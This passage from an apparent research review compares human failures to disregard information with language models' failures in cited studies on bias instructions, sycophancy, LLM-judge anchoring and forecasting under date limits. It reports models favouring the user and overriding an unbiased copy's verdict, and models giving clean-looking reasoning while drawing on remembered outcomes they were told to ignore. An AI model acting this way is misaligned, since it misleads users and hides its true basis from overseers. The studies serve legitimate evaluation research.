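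The reported outcome also changed which details seemed important. One passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who read of a British victory rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78, against 4.28 for students who read of no outcome. Students who had to ignore a British victory showed the same kind of shift. Fischhoff proposed that people immediately combine an outcome with everything else they know about the event, a process close to story building, which makes the combination feel natural and its effect hard to notice. People also underestimate how much their view has changed, so they don't know how much to undo.

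Later work on memory suggests that the change can spread beyond the fact itself. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß et al., 2023) reports that people recalled their old estimates as closer to the truth even when they had learned only about other, similar objects. They also became better at estimating new objects. Someone trying to disregard a useful fact would therefore also have to set aside the improvement it brought.

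If reconstruction is the problem, sincere effort and stern reminders should not help much. *I knew it all along* reports that in a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, the bias persisted even when people knew about it and were told to avoid it. People should also find surprising facts harder to set aside, because those facts had the largest effect on Fischhoff's students and so leave more to undo.

It is unclear how general hindsight bias is. FORRT's replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failed ones. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with an average effect of 0.12. Blank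 and colleagues (2026), quoted by Mark Rubin, conclude that researchers have overestimated how general the bias is.

Fischhoff's results varied a lot between passages. Among students who had to ignore the outcome, knowing it still raised their estimates by more than 13 points on average for two psychotherapy cases, but by only about one point for the war in Nepal. Fischhoff attributed the weak Nepal result to chance. Even so, 0.85 seems to describe a bad case rather than how people always respond.

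### Wanting the right verdict

Some jurors may be able to disregard evidence but prefer not to. They want to reach the right verdict, and if they still believe the evidence, obeying the judge means risking a verdict they think is wrong. If this explanation is right, an instruction to disregard evidence should fail when the evidence seems true and the objection has nothing to do with its truth, but succeed when the judge or a lawyer gives jurors a reason to doubt it.

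Kassin and Sommers's results fit this well, as do those of Fein and colleagues. When a defence lawyer questioned why the press had printed the evidence, or why the prosecutor had brought it up, jurors in Fein and colleagues' research reached verdicts like those of jurors who had never heard it.

Jurors may also think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) showed 288 mock jurors a videotaped trial, and inadmissible evidence of innocence made them less likely to convict. If they really did obey instructions to disregard evidence of guilt, this preference could be one reason.

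But motivation can't be the whole explanation. The $0.50 bonus that Engel and colleagues offered gave jurors a reason to obey, and the wiretap still influenced them, though such a small sum may not have made them try very hard. Motivation also doesn't explain well why settlement demands swayed the judges in Wistrich and colleagues' study.

The evidence best fits a combination of weak motivation to set information aside and difficulty working out what one would have concluded without it. People who no longer believe a fact can reconsider the case without it. People who still believe it have less reason to try, and those who try tend to correct too little for its influence. A sterner instruction changes neither their belief in the fact nor their estimate of its influence, which would explain why firmness doesn't reliably help. Instructions occasionally backfire, perhaps because people resist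 being told what to ignore (reactance) or because an objection draws extra attention to the information.

### Which explanations could apply to a language model

Story building and failed reconstruction could both have counterparts in a language model, because they only require the model to process the information together. The activations a model computes for one sentence usually depend on the sentences before it. If a loan file describes the applicant as a woman, that word can affect how the model represents a later gap in employment. An instruction at the end of the file to ignore gender doesn't undo this. To reach the decision it would have made without knowing the applicant's gender, the model would have to compensate for everything the word had changed, and it might do this badly for reasons quite unlike a student's.

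Ironic process theory is harder to apply to models. The theory depends on an effortful process failing while an effortless one continues, and it isn't clear what in a model would correspond to either process. An instruction to ignore gender does add another mention of gender to the context, though, and researchers can look for the effect of that mention in the activations.

The explanations based on reactance and motivation assume more about a model. The first requires something like a preference for unrestricted judgment, and the second requires something like an aim of answering correctly that competes with the instruction. Training that rewards correct answers might produce such an aim, but whether it does is an open question. An informative experiment would give a model the same fact with different reasons to disregard it, as Kassin and Sommers did. If the model kept using the fact when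 the objection was legal but stopped when the objection was that the fact was unreliable, the motivational explanation would become more plausible. This result would not prove it, because a model could also have learned that pattern from text about how people treat evidence.

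## When the information is in the prompt

A researcher can delete words from a language model's prompt and ask the same model again, whereas finding out what jurors would have decided without a tape requires asking different jurors. Christian and Mazor used this difference in their experiment, which makes it the closest counterpart to a mock-jury experiment with a true blinded baseline. Researchers have also simulated juries with language models, but *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), for example, tested how the models reacted to defendants' emotional statements, rather than to evidence a judge had excluded.

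### Sixty-five decisions about people

The researchers filled in each of their 65 scenarios with every combination of two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), which gave 520 prompts. They also wrote one blinded version of each scenario. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model from OpenAI.

Some prompts ended with the plain question. Others told the model not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to say what it would have decided if it hadn't known them. A longer version asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race and gender. To make sure the rewrite was perfect, the researchers wrote it themselves and inserted it as if the model had written it. They then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to answer from the rewrite alone.

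The table gives the average distance from the blinded decision, in log-odds:

| Prompt, with race and gender in the context | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "If you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Rewrite the case without the facts | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The wording that asked most directly for the blinded decision did worst.

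The gaps between groups mostly shrank, but both models still favoured Black people under all three one-line instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under "ignore" and "if you didn't know". After the rewriting, neither race nor gender had a statistically detectable effect on either model's answers.

Gaps can shrink while distance grows if an instruction moves everyone's result together. For example, adding 3 to the log-odds of "yes" on every file leaves the gap between women and men unchanged but raises every result by 3. The "if you didn't know" instruction had a similar effect, making "yes" much more likely, particularly in cases that the blinded model would have refused. On average, the rewriting made GPT-4.1 more generous than its blinded version and Qwen less generous than its own.

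People can sometimes pretend rather well not to know something. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips showed adults where the ships were in a game of Battleship, or the hidden word in Hangman, and asked them to play as though they didn't know. The pretenders accurately mimicked several features of genuine play, including the total number of guesses needed to reach the solution. But two players can need the same number of guesses while guessing quite different things. Christian and Mazor's distance measure is a harder test because it compares the answers case by case.

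### How much of the distance comes from the wording

An instruction to ignore information can change a model's answer even when the prompt contains no such information. Comparing instructed prompts with blinded ones therefore isolates the influence of race and gender only if both contain the instruction. Christian and Mazor describe their blinded prompts only as scenarios without race, gender or gendered pronouns, and do not mention an instruction. In their other experiment, on disputes, they give the full blinded wording, which contains just the plain question. So the instructed prompts probably differed from the blinded ones in both the instruction and the information about race and gender.

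The researchers also wrote the opening words of Qwen's answer and varied them with the instruction. Under "ignore", for example, the answer began with a statement that it was "ignoring gender and race". They wrote no opening for GPT-4.1, so only the user's request changed for that model.

The drift towards "yes" would be expected if the wording itself affected the answers, but it doesn't prove that it did. The distances without any instruction, 1.34 and 3.85, don't have this problem if the blinded prompts also asked the plain question. Noise may inflate GPT-4.1's figures a little, because identical calls to that model returned noticeably different probabilities. The researchers averaged 50 calls for each prompt, but any remaining noise still adds to the distance because the measure ignores the sign of each difference.

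A lender who wants blinded decisions from GPT-4.1 and tells it to "ignore" race and gender will get answers that differ from those decisions by 4.64 on average, whatever the cause. But the table can't show that race and gender had more influence with the instruction than without it.

The group gaps are better evidence on that point, since the woman's prompt and the man's contain the same instructions. They show that the instructions sometimes clearly backfired. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 with no instruction and women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing. In the same scenario, Qwen went from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate. Christian and Mazor chose this scenario as an illustration and report such reversals only in "a subset of cases", so it would be wrong to treat it as typical.

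### Taking the user's side

The dispute experiment concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or favour the person they are talking to. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes between two people, over matters such as an overhanging tree, an inheritance or how soon to wash the dishes. Each person's account was a separate paragraph. The model always saw both paragraphs in full, labelled "my side" and "their side", and had to choose between them. To change whether the user was, for example, the tidy flatmate or the messy one, the researchers swapped only the labels and the order of the paragraphs.

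They then measured how much a model's support for one party rose when that party was the user. A rise of zero would mean the user's identity made no difference on average. With no instruction, the rise in log-odds was 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1, though GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes.

Qwen stayed above 11 under every instruction. GPT-4.1 improved to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most instructions, including those to ignore that one party was the user and to answer as if it didn't know which party was the user. But when the prompt told it not to be sycophantic or "biased in my favor" merely because the user had asked the question, the figure fell to −5.94, which means GPT-4.1 has about a 5% chance of siding with the user in an otherwise even dispute.

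The wording problem doesn't explain this reversal, because both versions of each dispute included the same instruction. One possible explanation is that "biased in my favor" indicates which way to correct but not how far. Fischhoff's students faced a similar problem when they had to estimate how much a reported outcome had changed their minds, though they corrected too little. An instruction to ignore the user's identity doesn't indicate a direction, and GPT-4.1 still favoured the user under that wording.

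### Asking a fresh copy

Unlike a juror, a model can send the question to a copy of itself that has never seen the forbidden fact. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy with an empty context and returns its answer. A model told to ignore the applicant's race could send the copy the case with race left out, read its answer, and then respond to the user.

When the models could choose whether to use the tool, they called it in a minority of cases about race and gender. With the "ignore" instruction, Qwen called it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. With "if you didn't know", Qwen called it 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%. Neither model called it more than 1% of the time when told not to discriminate, perhaps because that instruction doesn't suggest imagining that they lack the information.

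Their redactions also leaked information. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them with the "ignore" wording and 18% with "if you didn't know". Qwen left them in most of its calls and sometimes stated race or gender outright. Some calls described the case but omitted the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

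The researchers therefore wrote correct redactions themselves and tested what the models did with the copy's reply. In the decisions about people, both models overwhelmingly followed it. Their answers were closer to the blinded decisions than with any other method or with no instruction, and no longer showed statistically significant bias for or against any group.

In the disputes, where the redaction replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters, the models deferred to the copy less evenly. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when it had sided with the user and 76% when it had not, and Qwen did so 94% and 89% of the time. The paper also gives Qwen an overall rate of 85%, which cannot be right if the rates for both cases are higher. Some bias towards the user remained under every instruction, but much less than without the copy.

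Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they had seen an unbiased answer and overrode it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a difference of five to seven percentage points. The model making the final choice has still read which party is the user, and that label can affect how convincing it finds each side. When the copy disagrees with the user, the model may overrule it more often simply because the copy's answer seems wrong. This would be the original bias in a weaker form, and the model would not need to recognise it.

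If only the blinded decision matters, the simplest course is to use the copy's answer and leave out the informed model. Having the informed model consult a copy makes more sense when it needs the fact for another task, such as checking from a date of birth that an applicant is old enough to sign a contract. This consultation also leaves a written record of what information the copy received and whether the informed model overruled it.

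### Results from newer models

Both of Christian and Mazor's models were old by late 2026. The nearest test on recent models is Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), which adapts Fischhoff's design. It used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated how likely an outcome was, either without knowing what had happened or after being told that this outcome had occurred and instructed to set that knowledge aside and predict "from the situation alone".

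Fischhoff's students still rated the reported outcome about 9 points too high, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated it slightly too low. The lower confidence bounds on the average overcorrection were 1.2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.8 for Sonnet 5.5. Jhang ran Gemini at two reasoning settings, and its bounds were 0.3 at the low setting and 2.4 at the high one.

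Jhang also asked for the same reconstruction without the instruction to set the outcome aside. Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher without it, and Gemini's at the high setting were 0.9 points higher, so the instruction did lower them. Some of the overcorrection may come from the prompts' wording, because even this version asked the models to look back and reconstruct a prediction, while the uninformed version just asked for one. The average also keeps the sign of each difference, so errors in opposite directions may cancel. Still, these models show no sign of the strong shift towards a known outcome that Fischhoff found in people.

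Not all newer models handle a user's opinion so well. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) added hints such as "It is probably not the case" to contested yes/no questions, and compared how often a model said "yes" when the hint pointed towards "yes" and when it pointed away. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large 3. Telling the models not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer partly reduced the hints' influence on some models and increased it on others, including Llama. The instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is also when the hints had the most influence.

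A more elaborate prompt with ten worked examples worked better. Each example covered, in order, what the opposite hint would have led to, what general knowledge suggests, and what the answer would be without the user's assumption. Bhalla and Gligorić's score is the base-10 logarithm of the rate of "yes" after a hint favouring "yes" divided by the rate after a hint against it. Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40, where "yes" was about 25 times as common after the favourable hint, to 0.02, where the two rates were nearly equal. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to resist the user, overcorrected. After the most confident hints its score was −0.37, so it said "yes" less than half as often when the user pushed for "yes" as when the user pushed against it.

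This success is closer to closing the gap between groups than to recovering the decision the models would have made without the hint. A score near zero means that opposite hints lead to "yes" equally often, but both rates could still differ from the rate with no hint. The elaborate prompt also let the models write out several steps, while the simple instruction allowed only a one-word answer, so the extra writing may explain part of the improvement.

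Instructions against sycophancy can also discourage behaviour that the user wants. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested models on factual questions after the user had stated a wrong belief. Adding such an instruction reduced some errors, but with reasoning switched off, it also turned about a fifth of the correct answers from DeepSeek and Doubao into expressions of uncertainty. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that suppressing sycophancy can make models less likely to change an answer when the user supplies real evidence. A user's message often contains both an opinion and a reason for it, and a model instructed to discount the opinion may discount the reason as well.

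Models show the same mix of lingering influence and overcorrection when a text corrects itself, a task that involves no social judgment. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave nine models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", and measured the probability of each day when the text went on to confirm the date. In a control version, Thursday was the day of a dinner instead, so both versions mentioned it equally often. In eight models, the withdrawn day was more likely than in the control, by 0.6 to 2.3 in log-odds. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of Christian and Mazor's two models, it was less likely than in the control.

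A model told not to mention something may still give it away in its writing. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested this by giving models a secret word and then having them write. Without a request for secrecy, four models' writing gave the word away 97 to 100% of the time. Telling them not to reveal it lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points. The instruction made no difference for Claude Opus, whose rate without it was 78%.

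### Grading a text after seeing an earlier score

Christian and Mazor's remedy depends on models following a verdict that appears in their context. The same tendency is a fault when a model is supposed to grade independently. Companies now use language models to grade other models' output, often over several rounds of revision, and the grade from one round can remain in the prompt for the next.

To measure the effect, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions, all of moderate to good quality. Some prompts contained only the text and the grading criteria. Others added a note with an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The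 score therefore contained no information about the text, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

| Model | Change in average grade | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
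| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The grades fell by a statistically detectable amount in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, and the two increases in pass rate could be due to chance. The note also marked the text as a revision, so the earlier score may not have caused the whole effect. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave a 5 with 93% probability when there was no note and a 4 with near certainty when there was one, almost regardless of whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

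In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models grade the same answers with and without seeing what other participants had said about the question. The opinions shifted different graders' ratings in opposite directions, so they don't always pull a grader towards them. A company therefore couldn't remove the influence by adding the same correction to every grade.

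Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried a warning. It told the model to "Disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata", explained that these were for tracking purposes, and said that they must not influence the judgment. They tested it with GPT-4.1 on a single summary, along with a prompt that required step-by-step analysis. Importantly, they also ran each prompt without any note to disregard:

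| Prompt | No earlier score | Earlier score shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning to disregard | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

The warning did not reduce the difference. It raised the grade by about a quarter of a point even when there was nothing to disregard. A tester who compared the warned grade of 4.043 with the plain blinded grade of 4.245 would therefore have found a shift of only 0.20, and might have wrongly concluded that the warning removed half the influence. Christian and Mazor's design probably leaves in this wording effect, which may have worked in the opposite direction there and made their instructions look less effective than they were. The effect here was more than half the size of the influence under test, though one model grading one text can't show how large such effects usually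 are.

The warning did stop the size of the earlier score from affecting GPT-4.1's grade. Under the plain prompt, each extra point on the earlier score raised the grade by about 0.27. With the warning, the presence of the note still lowered the grade. Perhaps the model disregarded the number but still treated the text as a revision of something that had failed.

Step-by-step analysis made the difference larger. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) also found no benefit from longer deliberation, as the reasoning version of a model was never less biased than the ordinary version. Having the model restate an irrelevant number before answering seemed to help, lowering the number's influence on all five test questions. However, the effect was modest and not statistically significant, and for one model the number's influence increased.

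The warning worked better on a practical task. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort human-labelled marketing messages into three categories, including compliant and prohibited. For 219 messages that an older system had labelled correctly, they told GPT-4.1 that the system had given a different, wrong label. This lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. When the prompt included the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label.

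With the warning, the total number of correct answers stayed at 163, but individual answers still changed. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label on seven messages it had sorted correctly before the prompt supplied that label, so at least seven others must have gone from wrong to right. Without the warning, it had switched to the wrong label on 17 of 167 messages, so the warning did help. The estimate of no overall loss is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 4.6.

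The warning helped less on 222 other messages that the older system had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could. With the warning in both prompts, the figures were 29.7% and 22.5%.

### Warning a model that its source is incomplete

A warning can also give a reason to doubt the information instead of an order to disregard it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards, which later documents often replace. Four models had to check answers that cited a standard and say whether the standard was still in force on a given date. They saw the title, date and abstract of both the old document and the newer one, with any sentence announcing the replacement removed.

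In some prompts they also saw a line from an official-looking record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, so for 24 outdated standards it wrongly reported "in force". Another version added a warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each model caught:

| Model | No record | Record says "in force" | Same record, with warning |
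|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The faulty record greatly reduced the number of catches, and the warning restored nearly all of them in three of the four models. For Claude, which had fewer catches to recover, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Describing the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger had a similar effect on those three models. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" had little effect.

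The warning brought back false alarms along with correct detections. The test included 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, so they were still in force and the record was correct about them. With no record, GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of them replaced, Gemini six and Claude nine. Adding the record without a warning reduced these errors to zero for GPT-5.5 and Gemini and to four for Claude. With the warning, they rose again to eight, six and seven, respectively.

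If the aim was for the models to decide as they would without the record, the false alarms are part of the success, because the blinded models made them too. Someone who wanted accurate checking would see them as a drawback. They are also hard to avoid, because once a model has the information that the record omits replacements, "in force" becomes weaker evidence about every document, and the model can't identify which "in force" lines are wrong.

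These results fit the pattern in Kassin and Sommers's murder trial, where jurors disregarded a recording more completely when they had reason to think it worthless than when the police had obtained it illegally. Shah and colleagues' warning was about whether the record was reliable, while Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that the earlier scores were for tracking, which is no reason to think them wrong. But the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and the instruction to disregard worked fairly well on the marketing messages. A proper test would vary only the reason given for disregarding the information.

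Shah and colleagues' counts suggest that the warned models kept relying on the record when it listed a replacement, and that three of the four largely stopped relying on it when it listed none. For the other 24 outdated standards, the record still listed the replacement correctly. Without the record, Gemini caught 20 of these, GPT-5.5 23, Claude 20 and Gemma 18. With the record and the warning, all four models caught all 24. Shah and colleagues interpret the results differently. They think the warned models had mostly gone back to judging from the texts alone.

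## When the knowledge was learned in training

Facts stored in a model's weights are a particular problem when testing how well models forecast. The surest test is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait. To save time, researchers often use past events instead, a method economists call backtesting. They might give a model the economic figures for May 2005 and ask it to predict interest rates a year later. A model trained on articles from 2006 may have already learned the answer, so a correct forecast is poor evidence that it could predict next year's rates.

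One solution is to use only events from after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, excludes earlier questions because models with recent cutoffs, such as GPT-5.4, can appear much more skilled than they are when answering them. But this leaves the fewest usable questions for the newest models, so some researchers keep the old events and tell the model to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this simulated ignorance in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, as opposed to true ignorance, where the model never learned of the events.

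Market researchers who use a model to play survey respondents need it to disregard what it knows about a product when a respondent has never heard of it. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a model's ratings of real items with its ratings of matched twins. For favourable items, the ratings still differed when the prompt said the model's character knew nothing about the item, which suggests the model's own knowledge was affecting its answers.

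### Forecasting under a date limit

Li and colleagues tested simulated ignorance in nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using 477 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions came before every model's training cutoff, so the models had probably seen them, while the other 276 outcomes came after every cutoff. Some prompts told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, earlier than any of the outcomes.

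The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

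The models still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, which should not have happened if the date limit had worked. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap, leaving 0.52 of the influence on the scale used for the jury experiments.

The average hides large differences between subjects. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. These figures imply a business gap of about 0.11 before the instruction, so the knowledge had been affecting those answers. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of elections and wars is harder to suppress because the training text covers them so heavily.

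Three of the nine models had training that rewards long reasoning before an answer. Their remaining gap was larger, at 0.086 against 0.064 for the other six. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help either group, and the gaps rose slightly to 0.097 and 0.067. An automated check found no reference to anything after the date limit in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the others', so reading the reasoning would rarely have exposed the problem.

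In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Its reasoning included a rough starting point of 10 to 20% based on past wars, but it forecast 4%, and there was no ceasefire. The lower number could reflect a memory of the outcome or an ordinary judgement about that war, and readers can't tell which from the text.

Li and colleagues think that training for correct answers teaches reasoning models to construct acceptable arguments for outcomes they remember. The models would then resemble a juror who cares more about reaching the right verdict than about following the law. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and another possibility is that these models remember more and so have more to suppress.

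All these gaps compare different questions, so they could arise because the later questions were harder. Li and colleagues checked this against early forecasts by Metaculus users, who scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of only 0.011. The paper compares this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, which seems to be the gap without the date limit. With the limit, the models' average gap was still about 0.07.

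The human comparison doesn't fully answer the objection. Metaculus users forecast from the news of the day, but a perfectly obedient model would forecast everything from what people knew in January 2023. The events of 2025 are harder to foresee from that date than those of 2023, so there could be a gap even if the model obeyed perfectly.

Comparing two models with different cutoffs gives a better reply. GPT-5.1's training text ends in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's around the end of that year, so only DeepSeek could have learned how most questions from the last quarter of 2024 turned out. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on those questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. DeepSeek wasn't the better forecaster in general, since it scored 0.23 against GPT-5.1's 0.21 on questions whose answers neither model could have learned. Each model's score also worsened sharply at its own cutoff,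 by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. Harder questions can't easily explain why the two models got worse at different dates.

Some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from knowing the background to events that autumn rather than their outcomes. The date limit ruled out that knowledge too, so using it would still violate the limit.

### Forgetting an event but keeping its consequences

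Date limits work better when the question is directly about the forbidden fact. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which are now old models. Some questions asked about facts, such as who was president of the United States at the date limit. Others asked what a word meant, so a model told that it was 2010 should have described "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. The limit worked about 82.5% of the time for facts and 70% for meanings.

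The third set covered the consequences of later events. For example, a model given a limit of 2018 had to say when the Tokyo Olympics took place. The right answer was 2020, the scheduled year, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the games until 2021. The models gave the answer appropriate to the date only 19.2% of the time. A model can leave out the pandemic and still give the postponed date, like the jurors who discard a taped confession but still find the defendant's late departure suspicious.

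Reasoning models did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70 to 72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48 to 53%, compared with 12 to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results, but the Olympics question gives a model two kinds of help that a forecasting question doesn't. The games normally take place every four years, so a model can work out that the answer is 2020. There were also only two options, so a model could guess that the date limit mattered and pick the one that hadn't happened.

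Other wordings can improve the results. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate the date limit in a short sentence, then recall relevant facts from before that date, with their years. On the questions about consequences, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling the model to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because open-ended reasoning brings up later events.

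The percentages depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the questions about consequences in Gao and colleagues' experiment and on 57% in Asai and colleagues' version, which used the same basic instruction but a filtered set of questions.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with date limits set zero to nine years before each event. They used only events that the model could date correctly. The correct answer was always "no", but the model gave it in only 72% of cases, so knowing an event's date isn't enough to make a model exclude it. The two-step prompt raised this to 89.5%, but any prompt that made the model say "no" more often would also have raised the score.

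### Giving the model a false date

An economist who can't remove the outcome from a model's weights may be able to hide which period the question is about. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) used this approach to check whether models obey a date limit. In one prompt, they forbade any knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from the figures provided, and added, "Today is May 15, 2005." They gave the current interest rate, economic growth and inflation, and asked for the interest rate a year later. A second prompt had the same figures and limit, but set the date to 15 February 2030.

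A model that ignores everything after May 2002 should respond to both prompts alike, since it would have no specific information about either 2005 or 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev ran such pairs for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, collecting 100 forecasts from each prompt. They tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 on forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. All three models failed this test for all three quantities, with especially large differences between the two prompts' forecasts around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

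The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models usually interpreted these numbers as the start of a recession, and their forecasts were lower. With the 2030 date, they emphasized inflation more. Kimi-K2 often referred openly to events after its November 2005 limit. DeepSeek didn't always do so, and Eliseev and Seleznev found its argument for a recession quite logical until they saw what it concluded from the same figures dated 2030.

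A second version of the test allowed the models to use knowledge up to the real forecast date. They failed again, but this failure is harder to interpret because a model forecasting from May 2021 was allowed to use knowledge of the pandemic, which alone would make its forecast differ from one for 2030. But some answers did use information from after the forecast date. When forecasting inflation from August 2008, Qwen3 cited the fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

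Eliseev and Seleznev note that a model might fail because it reacts to the year 2030 itself, or because it misreads the task and treats the forecast date as the limit. To test the first explanation, they compared forecasts for different future dates using the same figures. These forecasts mostly differed much less than those made with the real and false dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, and for the figures from February 2025, the choice of future date mattered about as much as the choice between the real and false dates. Neither effect was large enough to explain the differences across the whole period.

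Passing also wouldn't prove that the model followed the instruction. It might recognise November 2008 from the figures alone and use what it remembers, whichever date it is given. Even so, the 2030 forecast is the closest thing here to a blinded decision, because the same model makes it from the same figures.

### Whether models know what they know

To obey a date limit, a model has to recognise which of its knowledge comes from after that date. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested a similar ability with 2,226 facts about American share prices, economic statistics and interest rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. The models first picked the correct value from a short list. A separate prompt listed every value twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once with a statement that it was guessing.

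The researchers also asked for a prediction, with and without the words "Assume that today is" followed by a past date. They left out numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value when they measured accuracy. Guessing would then be right about 27% of the time.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't know | Claims to know the outcome, without and with a past date | Accuracy of predictions, without and with a past date |
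|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 39%, 1% | 76%, 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 37%, 46% | 44%, 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 33%, 4% | 43%, 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 63%, 0% | 41%, 41% |

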